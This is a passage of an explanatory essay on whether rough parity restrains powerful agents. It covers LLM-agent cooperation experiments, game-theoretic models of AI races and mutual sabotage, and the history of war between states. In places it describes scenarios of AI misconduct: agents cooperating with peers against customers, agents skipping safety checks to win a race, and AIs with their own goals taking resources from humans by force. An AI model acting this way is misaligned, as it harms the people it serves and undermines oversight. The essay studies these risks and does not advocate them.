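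In *The effect of power asymmetries on cooperation and punishment in a prisoner's dilemma game*, Bone and colleagues (2015) paired strong punishers with weak ones and found little benefit from punishment. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well didn't help, and it sometimes provoked retaliation. The two results may be compatible, because people in a pair know who punished them, whereas a group can share the work of enforcement.

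*Asymmetric power boosts extortion in an economic experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) tested a different kind of power. After every ten rounds of a social dilemma, one randomly chosen group member could replace one of the others. Cooperation generally went up, but almost half of the players with this power used it for extortion, meaning they cooperated just often enough to keep the others cooperating and took a larger share of the gains. Judged only by the cooperation rate, the inequality would have looked like a success. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of language models sharing a resource did much worse when one agent could take whatever the others had left.

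None of these experiments included people outside the group of players. The players kept all the gains from cooperating, so the results can't show whether equals would also restrain each other from harming outsiders.

### Populations of language-model strategies

Researchers have since run evolutionary models with strategies written by language models. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o turned each description into a short program. Twelve players then met in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each player used a program drawn at random from those written for its attitude. After every tournament, a copy of one player replaced a randomly chosen player, and players that had earned more were more likely to be copied. This continued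 until all twelve had the same attitude.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models. The table shows how often the population ended up entirely aggressive in both studies under the plainest prompt. In the last column, each action had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Start: 4 of 12 aggressive | Start: 8 of 12 aggressive | Start: 8 of 12, with errors |
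|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the players had the same payoffs and information, and a single model wrote all of their strategies. GPT-4o's strategies ended in aggression about five times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6's when both started from the same aggressive majority. One reason is that GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against an aggressive opponent, while its cooperative ones earned only 1.55, so aggression scored better where most players were already aggressive.

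The comparison between companies is harder to interpret. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so the results may partly reflect coding skill. The two Google models also differed from each other. Both studies show that populations of equally able models can reach very different outcomes, but neither mixed models of different ability, so they don't show whether unequal populations would do worse.

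The tendency towards cooperation also depended on the models being bad at aggression. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its strategies, the average payoff of the aggressive ones rose from 61 to 91 per cent of that of the cooperative ones. Populations that started with an aggressive majority then became entirely aggressive in 59 per cent of runs, up from 12 per cent. If better models are also better at exploiting others, this source of cooperation may not last.

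Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, earlier let the models see the strategies of successful predecessors. Twelve agents started each generation with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect its recipient to repay it. But donors saw how recipients had treated others, so a generous agent could benefit from its reputation. The richest six survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

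Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to give generously and to punish free riders. Groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash earned less, and those running on GPT-4o earned the least and became more distrustful. When the agents could also spend resources to punish each other, only the Claude groups benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model. These models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current systems, but the prisoner's dilemma studies also found that results depend on the model and the starting point.

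Selection may not have caused all of these changes, since the strategies a model writes for new agents might drift in some direction regardless of which agents survive. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule this out. Pilgrim and colleagues' own experiment, which tested arithmetic rather than cooperation, included populations in which survival was random. Accuracy in those populations still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, they couldn't distinguish the rise from chance, but without the random-survival populations it would have been easy to credit such a rise to selection.

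### Agents that firms copy and edit

Vallinder and Hughes compare the release of new models to cultural evolution. Models and prompts vary, later ones inherit from earlier ones, and users and developers keep what works. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the users' part in this process in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each of 512 users chose one of three models and told it to take a selfish or a collective outlook. Users then tended to copy the choices of others whose assistants had earned more.

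Across three social dilemmas, groups of four ended up 57 to 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible welfare to the best, while groups of 64 ended up only 4 to 23 per cent of the way. In a small group, a few collective-minded users may end up together by luck and do well enough for others to copy them, but this is far less likely in a group of 64. In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute was also weaker in large groups, because a contributor got back half of each unit it gave in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Having the same rules for every user didn't prevent the collapse in the large groups.

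A developer can retrain every copy of its model at once, so the replicator equation doesn't bind companies as it does a population of users who copy one another. In the earlier example, reciprocators needed to pass 6 per cent of the population before they could spread. A company that ran a tenth of the agents could achieve that with one update. An update could just as quickly remove the agents' willingness to retaliate, leaving them open to exploitation. Developers can also select for traits other than earnings, such as good behaviour in safety tests. Some models of AI races apply the copying rule to the developers themselves, who imitate whichever rival's safety policy has the highest payoff.

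Selection can work on agents that have no information about it, though whether AI systems will evolve in any strong sense is still disputed. Pilgrim and colleagues gave groups of 20 agents arithmetic problems and never told them how they were paid or how well they had done. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When every answer earned the same fee and agents paid for each token of text they produced, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because the instructions that saved tokens also stopped agents from writing out their working.

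In that second market, the people who wanted correct answers were outsiders, so their losses didn't affect which agents survived. If companies keep whichever agents make the most money, the same process could favour agents that cooperate with their peers in ways that hurt customers, unless the customers can leave or someone makes the company pay for the harm.

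## Models of races between near-equals

A developer that skips safety tests can finish sooner. This gains it little if its nearest rival is years behind, but may decide who wins if the rival is a week behind. Parity can therefore make rivals reckless. In repeated dealings, an agent can punish a cheat later, but a race for a single prize may leave no later round. Most models of such races describe companies or countries that build AI. The reasoning also applies to AI agents that compete for one prize and can save time by skipping checks.

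### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e is how much a team dislikes a rival's safe win. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

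Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower stays behind if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Safety can't exceed 1, so the highest level at which the leader keeps its lead is

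s = min(1, Δ/e).

The paper reaches the same result. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows full safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows only s = 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader with the 0.1 lead chose s = 0.3, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth more to it than the 0.15 it would get by staying behind.

When the teams are exactly equal, neither ends up taking any precautions. Each cuts its precautions below the other's, much as two shops undercut each other's prices, until disaster is certain and both get 0. A team would get 0.5 if its rival won safely. But it can't bring this about by stepping back alone, because a rival that has already dropped its precautions will cause the disaster anyway.

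Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what they know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

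Adding teams usually narrows the gap between first and second place. The gap averages 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five, which accounts for the whole increase in the bottom row. The paper finds an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

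The teams are safest when they don't know their positions in the race, because a small cut in safety is then unlikely to change the result. In this example, two exactly equal teams keep full safety if neither knows its position, but give up all safety if both do, because they then know that the race is close.

### When careless developers are copied

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race with evolutionary game theory. It simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever has earned more.

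A race takes W rounds at normal speed. The two developers share a benefit b in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c each round. An unsafe one pays nothing and works v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. In the main examples, b is 4, c is 1, v is 1.5 and B is 10,000.

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize dwarfs everything earned along the way. If p is 0.6, a developer's average payoff per round, in units of B/W, is roughly as follows:

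| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/v. But safe development spreads more easily than unsafe development only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v), because only then does it do better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. At v = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe development takes over, although all the developers would earn more if they were all safe. The upper threshold rises when more than two developers compete, because a single unsafe developer can beat the rest.

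Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race, because a reciprocator has already lost the prize by the time it responds.

The model includes a simple sanction: an unsafe developer earns nothing in any round in which it is caught. In a short race this does not change either threshold, because one round's earnings are trivial next to the prize. In a race of a million rounds, unsafe development becomes rare if detection or setbacks are likely enough. To work in a short race, a sanction has to threaten the prize. In the example above, safe development would have the advantage if a regulator took the prize from unsafe winners at least 45 per cent of the time. Brin's informers would likewise need someone who can take a cheat's winnings.

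When p is below 0.33, developers as a group earn more by being unsafe, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. But they measure welfare only by what the developers earn, so anyone else's losses don't count. The developers all have the same abilities, so the model shows that parity doesn't prevent a reckless race, but it can't show whether unequal developers would behave better.

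### Races in which the gap varies

Several recent models also assume equal rivals. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation between two identical countries becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of rushing exceed the advantage of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise uses a symmetric race between two players.

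In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and they vary the gap between them. A country that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI. A country that pauses may still win, and its win is safe. C is how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe win is, so C = 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

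The table below follows from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about whether the technology can be built. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. Each cell lists the equilibria.

| C | Equal countries (50%) | Small gap (73%) | Larger gap (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Both race | Both race | Only the laggard races |
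| 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues say that forced racing dominates near parity. With these numbers, a small gap is worse than no gap when C is 2.5. The laggard is less likely to win if both pause, so it has more reason to race than an exact equal would, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore the laggard.

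At C = 5, a leader with a 73 per cent chance of winning pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too. Equals can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. So in this model, parity lowers the C at which a joint pause becomes possible, while a modest lead lowers the C at which it becomes certain.

Countries in this model choose only once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does, are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless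 of the risk no longer is.

In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm races to catch up. If safety research isn't too far behind, the leader slows or stops until its rival draws level, and the two then advance together. The leader's restraint therefore produces parity rather than resulting from it.

Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms keep new models secret until release. One firm can then build a lasting lead before the other notices, which is worthwhile at intermediate risk if the delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who monitor unreleased models could help.

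*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that can stop but never restart. If two identical firms see each other stop immediately, neither goes beyond a certain point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. They certainly will if each thinks the other is too likely to be irrational and never stop. The firms are equally matched in all three cases, so the different outcomes come from differences in monitoring and trust.

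Information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the Armstrong model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose a safety level once. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rival is doing while they can still respond, so a firm that slows down can expect the other to follow.

### One prize, one winner and costly safety

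The result that equal teams abandon all safety depends on safety work slowing them down. Suppose a full unit of safety lowers a team's score by k instead of 1. The same derivation gives s = min(1, Δ/(ke)). With e = 0.5 and k = 0.1, a lead of 0.05 is enough for full safety, compared with 0.5 in the original model. Teams at exact parity still choose zero safety as long as k is above zero, but this extreme result requires them to know their exact relative positions. If safety work also makes a system more useful, cutting it may not help a team win.

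A joint pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, equal countries can sustain one when C reaches 1.6 if the winner takes everything, and when C reaches 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 70 per cent as large.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looked at the prize more closely in a model of equally capable AI labs. The labs decide how much computing power to devote to research. If they devote more, they reach very advanced AI sooner but have less time to learn how to make it safe. Gan set the model up so that three racing labs take 18 months to get there and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Those figures come from a scenario, so only the comparisons in the table are informative.

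| Arrangement | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, arriving early matters half as much | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, arriving early doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs follow a common rule on research | 69 | 6% |

The labs are all equal in every row, but removing the reward for speed lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent. Adding labs raises the risk, partly because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

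Gan then supposed that every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can get ahead of the others, so the race for the prize disappears. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each takes the full danger into account. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule. This suggests that equals race when one of them can pull ahead, and otherwise have little reason to. Wiseman's price wars between equal firms fit this pattern. Real publication would be slower and less complete than in the model, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

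A single, final prize also rules out the retaliation that sustains cooperation in repeated dealings. An AI agent competing for permanent control of a resource is therefore closer to Han and colleagues' short race. An agent that bids for many small jobs is closer to their million-round race, because it can lose later work by cheating on one job.

In these models, a disaster is mainly a loss to the racers. Gan's common rule, for example, maximizes the labs' joint payoff and leaves out harm to everyone else. If the public has more to lose than the labs do, even labs that cooperate perfectly may move faster than is good for the public.

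### Mutual sabotage and verified agreements

Near-equals may still be able to restrain each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it also makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. They conclude that a state that cares most about survival should prefer to cooperate.

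Threats might restrain rivals that don't trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe one form this could take, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Major powers could already sabotage each other's AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks. If each expects the other to disable a project that threatens it, neither gains by rushing to build superintelligence. The proposal is modeled on nuclear deterrence, and its stated aim is to avoid attacks.

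This arrangement is stable only if both countries face a high enough chance of sabotage, though the two chances needn't be equal. Suppose a country gains V if its project succeeds and loses K if a rival wrecks it. It holds back if the chance of successful sabotage is above V/(V + K), which is one half when V and K are equal. A country years behind in AI can deter the leader if it can reach the leader's data centres, much as Hobbes's weakest man can threaten the strongest. A large lead would undermine deterrence if it let the leader protect its own project. Deterrence can also fail between near-equals, because each may be so close to finishing that the other has little time to notice a final push and stop it.

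In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising, partly because it would slow both sides down. But they doubt it could halt AI progress permanently, and warn that sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of a missile strike, which they regard as dangerously unstable. Protecting a data centre can thus make a rival feel less secure, which scholars of war call the security dilemma. Sabotage would be a weak deterrent among AI agents if the victim could restore itself from a backup.

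A verified agreement would avoid the need for such threats. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that the time available for an agreement between two countries runs out faster when they are more alike, even though neither can then count on winning. An agreement lasts only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance. Between equals, this means a cheater must need to build up a substantial lead before that lead becomes decisive. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make an agreement last longer.

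Current commitments don't limit speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies joined in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would slow only partly, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 57 per cent.

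*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that agreements between states also depend on whether governments would accept the monitoring involved. It suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other efforts fail, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

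## War and peace between states of similar strength

States are the closest historical example of powerful agents with no government above them. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether parity keeps states at peace, and they have data on thousands of pairs of states over two centuries. They usually define parity as having similar resources, such as soldiers and steel, as a stand-in for the ability to win a war.

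### Two theories of parity

According to balance-of-power theory, which Hans Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz made prominent, states restrain each other when none is much stronger than the rest. A state that tries to dominate its equals can't be sure of winning, but if one state is far stronger than the others, they can't stop it. Brin's argument about AI closely resembles this theory.

Power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed, predicts that parity makes war more likely. A dominant state arranges the international order to suit itself, and weaker states have to accept it. The risk of war rises when a growing challenger that dislikes the order becomes about as strong as the dominant state and has a real chance of overturning it. Organski thought a large gap was safer, because the stronger side gets what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish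 to fight.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that each theory emphasizes one of two effects. When a state becomes weaker, it is more willing to accept any particular demand, which makes war less likely. But its rival also demands more, which makes war more likely. Either effect could be larger.

Early statistical studies had conflicting results on whether states of similar strength are more peaceful. Powell lists one study that found equal states more peaceful, two that found them less peaceful, and two that found no significant relation. Another found that an even distribution of power was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth.

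### What the statistics show

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992), the standard template for later studies, covers all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Bremer examined seven conditions that might make a pair more likely to go to war. Taken one at a time, most were related to war in the expected direction, and war was more common between states of roughly equal power. When Bremer considered the conditions together, geographical closeness mattered most, followed by the lack of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. The absence of overwhelming superiority on one side ranked fifth, ahead only of the presence of a major power.

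Miller (2022), in *{peacesciencer}*, fitted a model of this kind to 103,919 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1816 and 2010, using only pairs that were neighbours or contained a major power. The outcome was the start of a militarized dispute, which can be a threat or a show of force as well as a war. Miller measured parity by dividing the weaker state's capabilities by the stronger state's. The coefficient on parity was 0.453, with a standard error of 0.036.

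That number depends on how the ratio is scaled. The peacesciencer package's worked example of a nearly identical model rescales the ratio so that one unit equals two standard deviations, roughly the distance between a lopsided pair and a fairly even one. If Miller's table uses the same scale, moving that far towards parity multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 1.6. A shared land border multiplies them by about 2.9.

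A more recent analysis of confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014 produced conflicting results. In *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of the online textbook *Death, Destruction, and Data*, Williams first examined which state starts a confrontation. Williams estimates that a state facing a rival with a tenth of its capabilities has about 21 per cent higher odds of starting one than a state facing an equal, and takes this as support for balance-of-power theory. Williams then examined whether a pair of states had a confrontation, regardless of who started it. More unequal pairs had fewer confrontations, which Williams takes as support for power-transition theory. Williams admits to not knowing why the results conflict.

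The two analyses may not conflict. Suppose two equal states each start two confrontations per thousand years, for a total of four. In an unequal pair, the strong state might start 2.5 and the weak one 0.5, for a total of three. The strong state starts the most confrontations of the four states, but the unequal pair still has fewer overall. The total is the better measure of whether parity brings peace, and by that measure parity does slightly worse. In both analyses, though, Williams found that the balance of power made a negligible difference to the chance of a confrontation.

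Even this small effect may not be due to parity. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, attributes the link between parity and conflict to how, when and where states form. States tend to emerge in regional clusters, and their capabilities change little afterwards. Neighbours that became independent together may therefore be similar in strength and also have reasons to fight, such as unsettled borders.

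Most of these studies also measure power poorly, using a state's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. Kenkel and Carroll, in the replication data for *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, report that the standard ratio of capabilities predicts how disputes turn out barely better than guessing. Such a noisy measure could make a real effect of parity look smaller than it is. Still, two centuries of data show no sign that pairs of states with similar strength are more peaceful than other pairs.

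### Whether balances form and last

Brin's plan needs parity to last, or at least to return after one agent pulls ahead. Waltz thought parity reliably returned among states, and wrote that "Hegemony leads to balance through all of the centuries we can contemplate". *The Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth, sets out to disprove this claim by looking beyond modern Europe, according to a 2008 review of the book.

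*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) summarizes the same group's work on cases spanning more than two thousand years. The group found no general tendency for systems of states to settle into balance. In ancient China, Qin conquered its rivals one after another, and Rome did the same around the Mediterranean. The potential victims of both had good reason to unite, but each could hope that others would resist in its place.

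*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) summarizes a review essay on four books about the subject. The essay likewise concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might hold, in which states sometimes balance against a threat but the system as a whole needn't end up balanced. Modern Europe, where several great powers stayed in rough balance for centuries, may be the exception that made the theory seem universally true.

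### Equal power and unequal benefits

Powell's explanation for the mixed statistics is that they leave out what each state already has. In the model, two states bargain over some territory. State A holds a share q of it and would win a war with probability p. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs A an amount c, so war is worth p − c to A on average. A is satisfied if it does at least as well by keeping its share:

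q ≥ p − c.

Suppose two states divide a territory worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If they are equally strong, each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so both are satisfied with half the territory. If state A holds only a fifth, it would rather fight, because 0.2 is less than 0.4. Now suppose A is weak and would win only 20 per cent of the time. It is then satisfied with a fifth, because it can expect only 0.1 from war. State B is satisfied too, because it holds 0.8 and can expect only 0.7 from war. So two equally strong states may be close to war while two unequal states with the same division of territory are at peace.

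A dissatisfied state doesn't always fight. If B knows that A's cost of fighting is 0.1, it can raise A's share from 0.2 to 0.4, just enough to stop A, which is equally strong, from attacking. In Powell's model, war happens only when B doesn't know A's cost. B then has to choose between a larger offer, which A is more likely to accept, and a smaller one, which leaves B more if A accepts it.

In Powell's main example, each state thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A's chance of winning is p and B offers it a share x, the chance that A attacks is p − x. B's best offer leaves a (1 − c_B)/2 chance of war, where c_B is B's own cost. If A's current share already makes the risk smaller than that, B offers nothing extra. Averaged over all of B's possible costs, the chance of war is d − d² when d, the gap between A's chance of winning and its current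 share, is at most one half, and 25 per cent when d is larger.

| | A's chance of winning | A's share | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power, equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal power, slightly unequal shares | 50% | 40% | 9% |
| Equal power, very unequal shares | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Unequal power, matching shares | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Unequal power, equal shares | 20% | 50% | 21% |

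The percentages depend on the assumed costs. But Powell shows that war is least likely when each state's share of the territory matches its share of power, whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as neither likes risk for its own sake. Both older theories describe special cases of this result. Power-transition theory fits the third row, where a challenger has caught up in power but still has a small share of the territory. If the territory is evenly divided, equal power is safest, as balance-of-power theory expects.

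In an earlier model by James Fearon, which Powell discusses, however, the balance of power doesn't affect the chance of war. One state seizes something, and the other must fight or accept the loss. But the mismatch matters even without Powell's bargaining procedure. *A Theory of Power Wars*, by Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, studies wars that change the balance of power without eliminating the loser, and also finds that the main cause of war is a mismatch, in this case between military and political power.

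Peace of this kind can be very unfair. The weak state in the fourth row gets a fifth of the territory only because it has a one-in-five chance of taking all of it. Under this model, parity among AIs might also do little for humans. Because humans own nearly everything and AIs own nothing, if AIs with goals of their own became able to take a large share by force, the gap between their power and their benefits would be wide, however equal they were to each other. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs hold property would narrow that gap by raising the AIs' benefits.

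### Why states fail to make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them from reaching it. If states A and B are dividing something, and war would cause each of them losses equal to 10 per cent of its value, both prefer peace whenever A's share is within 10 percentage points of its chance of winning. That range is 40 to 60 per cent if the states are equally strong, and 10 to 30 per cent if A has only a 20 per cent chance of winning. It is equally wide in both cases, so parity by itself doesn't make a deal easier to find.

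One obstacle is private information. A state knows more than its rival does about its own army and its willingness to fight, and has a reason to exaggerate both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not convince the Russians that its forces were better than they thought by announcing it, because they would have had no reason to believe it. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that might have ruined the plan. Parity probably makes this problem worse, because a hidden advantage often changes who would win when the two sides are level but rarely does when one is ten times stronger.

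The second obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

A change in relative strength creates the same difficulty more slowly. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from p₁ to p₂ in the next round and then stay there. Like the weaker firm in Wiseman's price wars, A can't credibly promise to ask for no more once it is stronger. Fearon shows that B attacks now if

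δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1−δ)².

Here c_B is the total damage the war does to B, measured in rounds of holding the whole territory. Suppose δ is 0.9 and c_B is 2. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 50 per cent, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. If it is about to rise only to 35 per cent, the left side is 0.015, so B does not attack.

In the first case, B starts a war to prevent parity because it dislikes the terms it would have to accept from an equal, even though it doesn't expect A to attack later. B would also attack to prevent a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, so the danger comes mainly from the size and speed of the shift. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

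Powell (2006) later argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all of Fearon's commitment problems, including disputes over territory that would make the winner stronger, as the Golan Heights did in 1967. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and emerging nuclear powers, concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal, and that a challenger reaching parity isn't especially dangerous.

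The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries close to building superintelligence. It argues that both obstacles, especially the inability to make binding promises, create a significant risk that a country will attack its rival before the rival builds it.

### When attack is easier than defence

A state that arms only to protect itself may still frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn, until everyone is less safe. Robert Jervis, who gave the classic account of this security dilemma in 1978, argued that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can build a fortress without alarming its neighbours because a fortress can't be used to invade them, but a missile built to deter an invasion can also be used to start one.

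Fearon objects that fear and weapons don't explain a war by themselves, because frightened states could still look for a deal. But an advantage to whoever strikes first can rule out every stable deal. The table applies Fearon's condition for this to two exactly equal states, each of which would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself.

| Chance that the side that attacks first wins | Shares for A at which neither side attacks |
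|---|---|
| 40% | 30% to 70% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 55% | 45% to 55% |
| 65% | None |

In the last row, neither state would give up the chance to strike first for less than 55 per cent of the territory, so no division could satisfy both. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Hobbes called striking first out of such distrust "anticipation".

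Fearon doubts that states have often been in that position. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they didn't reason that war was inevitable whatever they agreed. They had all lived at peace with the same weapons for years. More likely, the advantage of striking first left fewer acceptable deals, which made other problems harder to overcome. Some offensive technology may even discourage war. If it makes total defeat more likely without favouring whoever moves first, states that care mostly about survival have more reason to avoid fighting.

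### What the great powers did to everyone else

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia defeated Napoleon and then agreed to consult each other about disputes. France joined them in 1818. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, is one of the best historical examples of a cooperative norm among rough equals. Its members didn't fight each other until the Crimean War, almost forty years after Napoleon's defeat. But some of them also cooperated against outsiders. Austrian troops crushed a constitutional revolution in Naples in 1821 with the approval of Prussia and Russia, and a French army ended another in Spain in 1823.

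The partition of Africa is a starker case. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming African territory. A government that took a new stretch of coast had to notify the others and establish its authority there. By 1914, Europeans ruled nearly all of the continent except Ethiopia and Liberia. Britain, France and Germany had not gone to war with each other over any of it.

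The Berlin agreement obliged its signatories to look after the welfare of African peoples. The Belgian king, Leopold II, still ran the Congo as a forced-labour regime in which historians think millions died. The Congolese could not enforce the clause, and the governments that could have had little to gain from doing so. Campaigners in Britain and elsewhere helped shame Belgium into taking the colony from its king in 1908.

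On internet forums about AI risk, some people argue that AIs will need laws and property to live in peace with each other, and that humans could rely on the same laws. One reply compares this to a Native American tribe planning to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power. The Cherokee tried something similar with the United States. They signed treaties, adopted a written constitution and won a Supreme Court case in 1832, but the government forced most of them off their land a few years later.

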